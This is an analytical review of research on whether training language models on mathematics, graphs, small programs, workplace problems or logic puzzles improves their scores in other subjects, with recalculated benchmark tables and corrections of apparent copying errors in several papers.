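| Test | Content | Starting model | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
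| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Health-profession examinations | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
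| HaluEval | Spotting invented content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

On GPQA Diamond, which includes chemistry, SFT on thinking solutions added 13.3 points and reinforcement learning added 15.1. The gap is fewer than four of the 198 questions, so the two methods transferred about equally well to graduate-level science. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, SFT lowered the score by 7.8 points and reinforcement learning raised it by 10.9. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys instructions such as putting a title in double angular brackets, SFT lowered the score by 27 points and reinforcement learning barely changed it. None of the twelve tests covers economics.

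Some of the score drops after SFT look too large to reflect lost ability. The model trained on thinking solutions quadrupled its AIME 2024 score but fell slightly on OlympiadBench, another test of competition mathematics. Huan and colleagues ran the two tests with different evaluation software. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell factual from invented content, guessing should score about 50%. The same model scored 2.3%, so the software probably failed to extract most of its answers. Reinforcement learning rewards only answers that a program can extract, which may have given models trained that way an advantage on such tests.

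### The Transferability Index

To compare models that gained different amounts in mathematics, Huan and colleagues introduced the Transferability Index. For each test they compute the relative gain, (score after − score before) / score before, and average it over the tests in a group. The index is then

index = 100 × mean relative gain in the other group / mean relative gain in mathematics

If mathematics scores improved, a positive index means that scores outside mathematics also rose on average. The researchers compute one index for "other reasoning" (GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, ACPBench and HeadQA) and another for "non-reasoning" (the last four tests in the table).

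For reinforcement learning, the relative gains in mathematics are 3.28, 3.09, 0.45 and 0.21, with a mean of 1.76. The gains in other reasoning are 0.35 on GPQA Diamond, 0.37 on LiveCodeBench, 5.11 on ACPBench and 0.07 on HeadQA, with a mean of 1.48. The index is therefore 100 × 1.48/1.76, or about 84. ACPBench contributes 87% of the total gain in other reasoning because its starting score was only 10.7%, so even a small rise is a large relative gain. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with the usual four options would score about 25%, so the starting model was probably failing to give usable answers.

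| Training | Published index, other reasoning | Recalculated from the scores | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| SFT, no thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 |

Two published figures do not follow from the published scores. The 68.6 for SFT on thinking solutions may be a copying error, because it is also that model's ACPBench score. Correcting it puts SFT marginally ahead of reinforcement learning. Without ACPBench, reinforcement learning leads clearly and SFT shows no net transfer. The published average for reinforcement learning on these four tests is 60.0%, but the scores average 51.0%.

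The value of 741.5 shows another weakness of the index, which divides by the relative gain in mathematics. SFT on solutions without thinking produced a small gain there (18% on average), so the index exaggerates that model's gains and losses elsewhere. On the non-reasoning tests its index is −250, compared with −41 for SFT on thinking solutions, even though it lost less on those tests.

Differences in points are easier to interpret than the index. Over GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and HeadQA, the average score rose by 0.9 points after SFT on thinking solutions and by 9.5 after reinforcement learning. On the four non-reasoning tests, it fell by 24.6 points after SFT and rose by 7.6 after reinforcement learning. More than half of that rise came from CoQA, another test with a very low starting score. Reinforcement learning therefore still does better than SFT when measured in points, but its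 gains are modest without the tests that have implausible starting scores. Most of the gap on the non-reasoning tests comes from losses under SFT.

Huan and colleagues repeated the comparison by training on 232,000 questions from General-Reasoner, a project that uses reinforcement learning to train models on many subjects. The non-reasoning index was 38.9 for reinforcement learning and −56.6 for SFT, the same signs as before. The training questions include chemistry and business, so transfer explains only part of the higher scores outside mathematics.

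### Training on the model's own text

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT on a teacher's solutions in two ways. The model trains on text it wrote itself, and the training signal is a reward, which also makes wrong answers less probable. The 2025 comparison changed both at once. An experimenter can separate them by running SFT on the model's own correct solutions, which keeps the supervised loss but makes the training on-policy.

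The 2026 ICML version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* adds ablations, experiments that change one factor at a time. It concludes that on-policy training is the key to transfer across domains, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. This revises the first version, which drew the contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning.

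The SFT loss gives one reason to expect the source of the text to matter. A language model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities. When the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the target token, each update pushes up that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. A token with a probability of 0.90 gets a push of 0.10, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write. A teacher's solution contains many more of these than the model's own solutions do.

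*On the Generalization of SFT* (2026) tests a remedy called Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which changes one line of code to multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability, treated as a constant. The push becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the token at 0.90 and 0.0099 for the token at 0.01, so the least expected tokens now have almost no effect. The method beat standard SFT on difficult tests of mathematics, code and tasks that combine text with images. Presumably it would also do little to teach the model new facts, because the tokens that state them have low probability too, and this would matter more for chemistry than for algebra.

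*Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) likewise attributes most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning to on-policy data. It proposes one technique that changes the loss and another, hinted decoding, that makes the training texts more like what the model would write.

### Movement inside the model

Huan and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training moved the model from its starting point. One measure uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these lists vary most. The researchers ran the same questions through the model before and after training. Each time, they took the average position along the two main directions in each layer, then averaged across all layers. The shift is the straight-line distance between the two resulting points.

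| Training | Shift, mathematics | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Average non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning moved the hidden states least on all three kinds of question, but the size of the shift predicts the scores poorly. On the non-reasoning tests, reinforcement learning and SFT on thinking solutions produced nearly the same shift, yet their average scores differ by 32 points. SFT without thinking produced three times the shift of SFT with thinking and scored higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, tested with thinking off, had moved furthest from the same base model (129.8 on the non-reasoning tests), and Huan and colleagues treat it as the best available model of that size. The measure is also crude,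 because movements in opposite directions in different layers can cancel in the average.

The second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the trained model and those of the starting model:

KL = Σ P ln(P/Q)

where the sum covers all possible next tokens, and P and Q are the probabilities that the two models give to each. It is zero when the models agree completely. On MATH500 the divergence was 0.084 for reinforcement learning and 0.372 for SFT without thinking. To give a sense of scale, suppose that the starting model was evenly split between two tokens. A divergence of 0.084 corresponds to a trained model that splits them about 70 to 30, and 0.372 to a split of about 90 to 10. On IFEval the figures were 0.019 and 0.283, or splits of about 60 to 40 and 86 to 14. Reinforcement learning thus changed the model's behaviour moderately on mathematics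 and very little on instruction following, while SFT changed both a great deal. Huan and colleagues had switched off the GRPO penalty on drift, so the penalty cannot explain why reinforcement learning stayed so close to the starting model.

When asked to write a resignation email, the SFT model produced 158 tokens whose rank differed from their rank in the starting model, including several instances of "Wait". The reinforcement learning model produced 14. The counts partly reflect the length of the answers, but the example shows that the SFT model carried over a habit of second-guessing from mathematics, which doesn't help it write a short email.

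These results do not establish that a small shift causes transfer. Training on a model's own text tends to keep the shift small and may also protect the model's other abilities for a different reason. A small shift could explain why an IFEval score did not fall, but it can hardly explain why a GPQA score rose by 15 points, since a model that receives no further training has a shift of zero and gains nothing. A causal test would have to change the shift directly, for example by adding a drift penalty to SFT on the same teacher solutions and checking whether the lost abilities return.

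### Five ways to teach mathematics

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, found that some SFT on a teacher's solutions transfers well, which suggests that off-policy text is not always harmful. They compared five strategies: further pretraining on mathematical text, SFT on questions from science and engineering, SFT on short mathematical solutions, SFT on long ones, and reinforcement learning. For several of these they used models that other teams had already released.

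The table shows changes in percentage points relative to a comparison model without the mathematical training. LogiQA tests logical reading, and ARC-Challenge tests school science. The GPQA figures are for the full test in the first four rows and for GPQA Diamond in the rest.

| Strategy | Model | Comparison model | MATH | GPQA | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-Coder | +16.1 | +2.1 | +1.0 | +6.0 |
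| Further pretraining | Rho-Math-7B | Mistral-7B | +17.3 | −4.7 | +0.2 | −4.1 |
| SFT, science and engineering | MAmmoTH2-7B | Mistral-7B | +20.6 | −1.4 | −3.2 | +2.4 |
| SFT, short solutions | Math-CoT SFT | Mistral-7B | +10.2 | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| SFT, short solutions | s1.1-short | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | −1.4 | +3.5 | −5.8 | −12.7 |
| SFT, long solutions | s1.1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +7.5 | +10.6 | +8.5 | +2.1 |
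| SFT, long solutions | LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | +6.6 | +5.1 | +7.7 | +2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.9 | +11.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | SimpleRL | Qwen2.5-32B | +25.8 | 0.0 | +9.1 | +12.5 |

The strategies started from different models, so the table can't be used to rank them. The short solutions were used mainly to train Mistral-7B, an older and weaker model, and the long ones to train a strong 32-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions. Reinforcement learning started from base models, which improve with almost any reasoning training.

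Zhou and colleagues conclude, based mostly on DeepSeekMath, that further pretraining on mathematics generalizes to some extent. DeepSeekMath improved on six of eight general tests, while Rho-Math-7B improved on four and lost between four and five points on three of the others. They note that the questions in OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, overlap with the general tests more than ordinary mathematics training sets do. But Rho-Math-7B was trained on OpenWebMath, so overlap alone cannot explain why DeepSeekMath improved on more tests. DeepSeekMath started from a model specialized in code, and mathematical web pages may have given it ordinary prose and science that Mistral-7B, the model Rho-Math-7B started from, had already seen.

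The comparison between s1.1 and s1.1-short is much better controlled. Both start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and train on the same 1,000 or so questions. For s1.1-short, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the long solutions as short ones, averaging about 419 tokens. Over six tests outside mathematics, the model trained on long solutions gained 4.8 points on average and the one trained on short solutions lost 6.6. Both sets of solutions are off-policy, so the difference must come from the solutions themselves. However, s1.1-short also got slightly worse at mathematics, which suggests that the rewritten solutions were poor training material for this model in general.

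LIMO is the best evidence that SFT on mathematics alone can transfer, because the s1.1 training questions also include a few on law, English and logic. After training on 817 mathematics problems with long solutions, LIMO improved on all six tests outside mathematics, by an average of 7.2 points. The largest gain was on zebra puzzles, from 26.4% to 44.5%.

The model's answers also grew much longer on GPQA Diamond, from an average of 443 tokens to 3,990, as it checked its steps and tried other routes. On HumanEval they grew only from 173 to 228 tokens, and the score rose by 1.2 points. Longer answers did not always bring higher scores. On a test of predicting what programs do, s1.1 wrote 14 times as much as its starting model and scored 3.4 points lower.

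These results conflict less with those of Huan and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In both papers, training on long solutions to mathematics problems improved performance on graduate-level science. The severe losses in the 14B experiment were in instruction following, conversation and common sense, and Zhou and colleagues did not test LIMO or s1.1 on the first two. When Huan and colleagues evaluated released models, LIMO too had a positive index for other reasoning and a slightly negative one for non-reasoning tests. LIMO may have lost so little because it received less training. It was trained on 817 examples after extensive instruction tuning, while the 14B base model was trained on 47,000 problems and had no instruction tuning to preserve.

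Zhou and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on three popular SFT collections that cover code, general reasoning and a broad mixture of tasks. Each improved results on only a few tests. The poor transfer from short mathematical solutions is therefore probably a limitation of that style of training and has little to do with mathematics itself.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

If on-policy training is what matters, the choice of prompts and the source of the reward should make little difference. *Where and What to Reward?* provides a test because it varies the prompts and the reward independently. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects or ordinary chat. The reward came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with an answer key, or from a reward model, a network trained on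 human preferences that scores the whole reply without an answer key. Every run used the same version of Proximal Policy Optimization, the older method that GRPO simplified.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 49.0% | 65.8% |
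| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 38.9% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 45.5% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 79.4% |

In mathematics and code, all five runs improved by similar amounts. With a thousand chat prompts, scores reached 76.4% on MATH500 and 83.5% on HumanEval, close to the results with 5,000. The researchers checked whether the MATH500 gains came from better formatting. Only 1.8% of the starting model's replies had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20%. They did not check this for HumanEval, where the gains were three times as large.

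Conversational ability depended on both the prompts and the reward. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares replies with those of GPT-4, scores were about 65% with a verifier, regardless of the prompts, and up to 79% with a reward model and chat prompts. So the training signal matters for some abilities, even when all the training is on-policy.

The science results are weaker than those in mathematics and code. Mathematics training with a verifier did not change the GPQA Diamond score, and training on many subjects with a verifier lowered it by 4.5 points, or nine questions. Each model answered each question only once, so the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points. When the researchers repeated the chat run with two smaller reward models, the GPQA scores were 41.9% and 42.9% instead of 49.0%. These figures do not show reliable transfer to science, positive or negative. With Qwen3-8B-Base,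 all four runs gained between 2.5 and 6.6 points. This is more encouraging, but any single gain could still be due to chance.

Several differences could explain the contrast with the 15-point gain on GPQA in the 14B experiment. Huan and colleagues used a larger model and nine times as many problems, and allowed 16,000 tokens per answer during training, compared with 3,072 here. Longer answers may matter most, since LIMO's answers became much longer on the same test.

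*Where and What to Reward?* also includes an SFT model trained on 5,000 long mathematical solutions from a public collection. Its MATH500 score fell, and its GPQA score fell to 10.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet it scored 14.8% on AIME, slightly higher than any of the reinforcement learning runs. A model that does this well on the hardest mathematics is unlikely to have lost the ability to choose among four options, so its GPQA score is probably a poor measure of its ability in science. The SFT problems also came from a different collection, so this is not a clean comparison between SFT and reinforcement learning.

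### Conditions under which SFT transfers

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) challenges the common view that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. It finds that transfer from SFT on long solutions depends on the length of training, the quality of the solutions and the starting model. Scores outside the training domain fell at first and then rose above their starting level, so an experimenter who stops early may record a loss that longer training would have reversed. Poor solutions hurt transfer broadly, while long solutions with verified answers gave consistent gains across domains.

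Stronger starting models picked up useful procedures, such as going back after a mistake, even from a toy arithmetic game, while weaker ones copied only the wordiness. This is consistent with the success of LIMO, which started from a strong 32B model. It also means that results with small models may underestimate what SFT can do. The study also found that the models became less safe as their reasoning improved.

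The pattern of decline and recovery raises a doubt about the 14B comparison, in which SFT lasted for only one and a half passes through the problems. Huan and colleagues chose that length to match the number of questions seen in the reinforcement learning run. The comparison is fair in that respect, but SFT may have stopped when scores were near their lowest. Longer training might restore the LiveCodeBench score, but it is less clear that instruction following would recover, because each additional pass would give the model more practice at writing long mathematical solutions and none at following instructions.

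## Subject scores after training on graph problems, puzzles and other unrelated tasks

None of the experiments described so far reports separate scores for economics, chemistry and computer science. Two other studies do. One used training questions about networks and the other used questions about small computer programs, both far from most academic subjects. Two more studies, on workplace crises and logic puzzles, give no subject scores but argue at length that practice on unrelated problems teaches a way of reasoning that works anywhere.

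### Training on graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by links, such as towns and the roads between them. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models only on questions about graphs. They cut pieces with 5 to 35 nodes out of real networks and wrote each piece as a list of links, such as (1, 2), (2, 3). The training set had 2,000 questions for each of 50 kinds of problem, from counting the nodes to finding the shortest route through all of them. A standard software library computed or checked the answers.

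The reward depends on the kind of answer. A single number earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. A set of nodes is compared with the correct set and earns the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes the two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct set is {2, 5, 7} and the model answers {2, 5, 9}, the sets share two of four nodes and the reward is 0.5. For problems with many valid solutions, a program tests whether the proposed one works.

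Guo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models almost never solved the hardest problems, so they would have had little to learn from with GRPO alone. The researchers therefore first ran a short round of SFT on about 4,500 correct solutions to graph problems, all generated by the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then ran 300 steps of GRPO, sampling five answers per question.

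Accuracy on new graph problems rose from 32.1% to 66.2% for the 7B model and from 22.7% to 59.8% for the 3B model. On MMLU-Pro, the 7B model rose from 45.75% to 48.56%, while the 3B model fell from 38.53% to 37.11%. The 7B model also gained 1.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 2.0 points on MATH500, another mathematics test. The 3B model lost 2.7 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH500.

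### An impossible economics score

Guo and colleagues single out economics as intuitively less related to graph reasoning. They report that the 7B model's economics score rose from 46.87% to 68.76%. A 22-point gain from training on graph problems would be remarkable, and hard to reconcile with the 3B model's economics score, which fell from 46.21% to 16.26% in the same table.

Neither number can be an economics score, because MMLU-Pro has 844 economics questions and the number of correct answers must be a whole number. A model with 580 correct answers scores 68.72%, and one with 581 scores 68.84%, so no model can score 68.76%. The earlier figure is also impossible, since it falls between the scores for 395 correct answers (46.80%) and 396 (46.92%).

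Both scores reported for economics match the question counts of other subjects. Mathematics has 1,351 questions, and 929 correct answers give 68.76%. Psychology has 798 questions, and 374 correct answers give 46.87%. The claimed gain in economics appears to compare the psychology score before training with the mathematics score after it.

One match could be a coincidence, and 68.76% would also fit law (757 of 1,101) or biology (493 of 717). But the row's 14 scores must belong to 14 different subjects, and the correct answers must add up to the reported total. Only one assignment meets both conditions. It gives 5,843 correct answers out of 12,032, matching the published 48.56%, and it shows that all 14 scores in the table are under the wrong subjects. The true economics score is 53.32% (450 of 844), which the table lists under computer science. The true scores for chemistry and computer science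 are 47.70% (540 of 1,132) and 53.90% (221 of 410).

In the starting 7B model's row, too, every score except mathematics is under the wrong subject. Only one score in that row fits economics (455 correct answers), only one fits chemistry (500) and only one fits computer science (220). All 14 counts add up to 5,505, or 45.75%, which again matches the published total. The 3B model's starting row is labelled correctly, but its trained row is not. Presumably someone pasted the scores in the order the evaluation software listed the subjects.

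The table below gives the corrected scores in per cent, recalculated from the published scores and the subject sizes. The correction is not by Guo and colleagues, and the third version of their preprint still contains the original figures. In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, they do not mention economics and claim only that graph training did not compromise general reasoning abilities.

| Subject | 7B before | 7B after | Change | 3B before | 3B after | Change |
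|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 53.91 | 53.32 | −0.6 | 46.21 | 44.55 | −1.7 |
| Chemistry | 44.17 | 47.70 | +3.5 | 31.18 | 31.80 | +0.6 |
| Computer science | 53.66 | 53.90 | +0.2 | 41.22 | 41.46 | +0.2 |
| Mathematics | 65.80 | 68.76 | +3.0 | 58.92 | 56.18 | −2.7 |
| Physics | 49.50 | 51.19 | +1.7 | 38.49 | 36.10 | −2.4 |
| Engineering | 27.04 | 32.40 | +5.4 | 19.40 | 20.95 | +1.5 |
| Biology | 54.53 | 62.76 | +8.2 | 54.25 | 53.00 | −1.3 |
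| Health | 48.53 | 49.88 | +1.3 | 37.65 | 37.78 | +0.1 |
| Psychology | 46.87 | 51.50 | +4.6 | 46.24 | 43.73 | −2.5 |
| Business | 55.89 | 51.71 | −4.2 | 45.25 | 42.46 | −2.8 |
| Law | 21.44 | 25.61 | +4.2 | 18.07 | 16.26 | −1.8 |
| Philosophy | 33.27 | 36.07 | +2.8 | 31.06 | 28.86 | −2.2 |
| History | 35.96 | 40.94 | +5.0 | 31.23 | 30.18 | −1.0 |
| Other | 42.64 | 46.43 | +3.8 | 37.34 | 34.42 | −2.9 |
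| Whole test | 45.75 | 48.56 | +2.8 | 38.54 | 37.12 | −1.4 |

The correction also removes two other gains that Guo and colleagues highlight. They report that the 3B model's health score rose from 37.65% to 53.00%, but 53.00% is its biology score, and the model answered only one more health question correctly after training than before. They also report that the 7B model's business score rose from 53.91% to 62.76%, but those figures are its economics score before training and its biology score after training. Its business score fell by 4.2 points.

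### The remaining gain

The change in the overall score does not depend on the labels. The 7B model answered 338 more questions correctly, a gain of more than four standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. The 3B model answered 171 fewer correctly, a loss of a little over two standard errors. Graph training therefore helped the 7B model across most of MMLU-Pro, raising its scores in 12 of 14 subjects, and probably hurt the 3B model slightly, as its scores fell in 10 of 14.

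The results for individual subjects are much less certain. The economics score fell for both model sizes, by amounts well within what chance could produce. In computer science, each model answered one more question correctly. Chemistry had the best result of the three, with 40 more correct answers for the 7B model, but that gain is less than two standard errors. The largest gain in any subject was 8.2 points in biology, which is about three standard errors, but it is also the most extreme of the 14 changes and so probably includes some luck.

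The published table includes the models after SFT and before reinforcement learning. The same counting method recovers their subject scores, and the counts again match the table's totals.

| Stage | 7B whole test | Economics | Chemistry | Computer science | 3B whole test | Economics | Chemistry | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.8 | 53.9 | 44.2 | 53.7 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 31.2 | 41.2 |
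| After SFT | 44.5 | 52.0 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.2 | 30.0 | 36.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 53.3 | 47.7 | 53.9 | 37.1 | 44.5 | 31.8 | 41.5 |

SFT on graph solutions lowered the 7B model's computer science score by eight points, and reinforcement learning on graph problems brought it back. The model probably knew the material throughout and SFT disturbed how it answered, since it could hardly have forgotten that much computer science and then relearned it from graph problems. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that SFT makes a model memorize patterns and reinforcement learning restores more general skills. This also fits Huan and colleagues' finding that SFT on a teacher's solutions damages abilities outside the training domain.

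Reinforcement learning raised the 7B model to about three points above its starting level but left the 3B model below its own. The effect of reinforcement learning alone is unclear. Guo and colleagues also trained models without the SFT stage, and these did well on graph problems, but the paper does not report their MMLU-Pro scores.

### Practice with small programs

In *Evolutionary Task Discovery*, Ye, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on three kinds of exercise about short programs. The model had to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program from a description and some examples. For a program that doubles a number, it might have to work out that 3 becomes 6, that 6 came from 3, or that doubling connects several pairs of numbers.

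Their method, EvoTD, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write the exercises. It describes each exercise by the algorithmic skills it requires, such as binary search, and by features that make it harder, such as input size. One operation makes exercises harder without changing the skills they require, and another combines skills in ways not yet in the collection. EvoTD then discards exercises that the current model always or never solves.

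Ye and colleagues compared this with Evol-Instruct, an older approach that prompts a model to make existing problems harder. The table shows some of the MMLU-Pro scores, in per cent.

| Subject | Starting model | Evol-Instruct | EvoTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 69.7 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| Physics | 69.9 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| Mathematics | 84.8 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
| Engineering | 44.0 | 45.2 | 47.7 |
| Computer science | 71.1 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
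| Law | 30.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 |
| History | 49.1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| Psychology | 68.1 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Economics, as published | 74.7 | 58.5 | 58.2 |
| Economics, inferred from the total | 74.7 | about 77 | about 77 |
| Whole test | 64.0 | 66.3 | 67.1 |

In the published scores, economics falls by more than 16 points after either kind of training, which Ye and colleagues do not discuss. The drop is almost certainly a copying error, because the two economics scores, 58.5% and 58.2%, are the same as those for the category "Other". The overall scores also point to an error. Weighting each subject by its number of questions reproduces the starting model's 64.0%, so the overall score is an average over questions. With 58.2% in economics, EvoTD's overall score would be 65.8%, but the published figure is 67.1%. Reaching 67.1% requires about 651 correct answers in economics, or 77%. Rounding in the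 published scores makes this uncertain by about a point, but economics probably rose by two or three points.

The overall gain of 3.1 points is about five standard errors. The chemistry gain of 5.6 points is about three standard errors, which makes it the best evidence in these studies that training without any chemistry can raise a chemistry score. Computer science gained less than chemistry, even though MMLU-Pro's computer science section includes questions about what a short program displays, which EvoTD trains on directly. Because of this overlap, the computer science gain is not pure transfer. It is 3.1 points, or 13 of the 410 questions, and could also be chance.

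Evol-Instruct accounts for most of the improvement outside the most quantitative subjects. It matched EvoTD in economics and came within 0.2 points of it in computer science. The design of EvoTD's exercises seems to matter mainly in chemistry, physics and engineering. Ye and colleagues likewise find the largest gains in subjects where they consider rigorous reasoning the limiting factor.

SuperGPQA allows a finer check because it reports how many questions in each discipline need calculation or formal reasoning: most in science and engineering, about a fifth in economics and almost none in law and philosophy. EvoTD raised scores by 3.3 points in science, 2.3 in engineering, 0.8 in philosophy and 0.4 in economics, and lowered them by 0.4 in law. The gains are larger in disciplines that need more calculation, except that philosophy gained slightly more than economics. This may explain why economics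 gained more on MMLU-Pro, where the economics questions are probably more quantitative, but either economics gain could be due to chance.

### The case for transferable structure

Answering a chemistry question and predicting a program's output may share a procedure: list what is given, work through it in order, check the result and stop. If so, a model that has the relevant knowledge but makes mistakes in applying it could improve in many subjects without learning new facts about them.

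Ubukata (2026) makes the fullest case for this view in *D-CoT*. The training data consist of workplace problems in seven areas, including cybersecurity incident response, supply chain logistics, regulatory compliance and crises at public events. A typical problem is to plan a recovery with no budget and no permission to restart the server. Qwen3-235B wrote a good and a bad response to each problem. The good responses use three tags to mark when the thinking switches between establishing facts and constraints, ordinary working, and exploring alternatives. The bad responses look competent but contain a specific flaw, such as proposing creative solutions before establishing the facts.

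Ubukata trained Qwen3-8B on 5,079 such pairs with Odds Ratio Preference Optimization. This method adds a term to the SFT loss that grows as the odds of the bad response, p/(1 − p), rise relative to those of the good one. In preliminary tests, plain SFT had made the model worse at other tasks.

Ubukata chose unrelated domains because, in an earlier attempt with topics closer to the benchmarks, the teacher model had reproduced material resembling the test questions. For the final data, Ubukata removed every sample that shared 13 consecutive words with a question in MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond, or that was too similar in meaning to one by a numerical measure. The similarity filter removed 102 samples for MMLU-Pro and none for GPQA Diamond.

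The model's MMLU-Pro score then rose from 55.7% to 64.7%, and its GPQA Diamond score from 43.0% to 52.8%. It did best on MMLU-Pro with a prompt that did not mention the tags. Ubukata concludes that the model had absorbed the structure and no longer needed the labels. Ubukata argues that knowledge cannot explain the gains, because the training data contained almost none that was relevant, and that the tags stand for operations any subject can use. The tags also correct a fault that Ubukata calls overthinking, which occurs in every subject. A model can keep doubting and recalculating a correct answer in finance as easily as in organic chemistry.

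The argument that the gains did not come from new subject knowledge is convincing. A plan for a failed server is very unlikely to teach a model organic chemistry, and the filtering is stricter than in most such studies. But this does not show that the gains came from structure. The training also made answers shorter, and the tests had a length limit, so scores may have risen because more answers fit within it.

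### Answers that ran out of room

On MMLU-Pro, the limit was 2,048 tokens per answer. The starting model used 1,742 on average, so it must have come close to the limit on many questions and probably hit it on a large share of them. In Ubukata's example, a question about discounting a promissory note, the starting model reaches the correct answer, keeps recalculating until it runs out of tokens, and receives no credit. The trained model used 1,496 tokens on average. Some of its nine-point gain must come from finishing more answers, but we can't tell how much without a count of unfinished answers on MMLU-Pro.

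On GPQA Diamond, the grading program could not extract an answer from 30.9% of the starting model's responses, compared with 4.2% after training. Among the responses with a usable answer, the starting model was right 43.03/69.09 = 62% of the time and the trained model 52.82/95.76 = 55%. The questions the starting model failed to finish were probably harder, so its higher accuracy here does not mean it was the better model. The trained model's higher overall score comes entirely from giving more usable answers.

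Ubukata tries to correct for this by counting each missing answer as 0.25 of a correct one, the chance of guessing right among four options. That gives 43.03 + 0.25 × 30.91 = 50.8% before training and 52.82 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 53.9% after it, a gain of 3.1 points instead of 9.8. (Two of the published corrected scores, 54.47% and 53.27%, don't match this formula, which gives 53.8% and 51.9%.) A three-point gain on 198 questions is within the margin of error.

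Even that may be generous to the training. Suppose that both models, given enough room, would have answered a share x of their missing questions correctly. The two scores are then equal when

43.03 + 30.91x = 52.82 + 4.24x

which gives x = 0.37. The starting model answered 62% of its finished questions correctly, so 37% on the unfinished ones is quite possible. In that case, the training would have added nothing to what the model could work out, and would only have taught it to stop in time.

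Shorter answers do not fully explain the gain, however. With a prompt that asked for the tags, the trained model wrote even shorter answers to MMLU-Pro, averaging 1,199 tokens, but scored 62.9%, about two points lower than without them. Finishing within the token limit is also a real skill, and useful to anyone who pays by the token. But the claim that training taught this skill is much narrower than the claim that it taught a transferable structure of thought. Rerunning both models with a far higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

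### Logic puzzles and mathematics

Logic puzzles are a purer test of the same idea because they need almost no background knowledge. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on seven kinds of puzzle: sudoku, nonograms (grids that the solver shades according to number clues), cryptarithms (sums in which letters stand for digits), magic squares, zebra puzzles, knights and knaves, and deciding whether all parts of a graph are connected. They rewarded correct intermediate steps as well as correct final answers. They trained one copy of the model on each kind of puzzle and another on all seven, then gave every copy seven mathematics tests but none in other subjects.

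Training a copy of the model on all seven puzzles raised its average score from 44.51% to 48.17%. Wong and colleagues attribute this to habits such as eliminating options that break a rule and checking that a partial solution is consistent. As evidence, they report that the gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, where systematic elimination should help most because easy problems need little more than arithmetic and the hardest often depend on a special trick.

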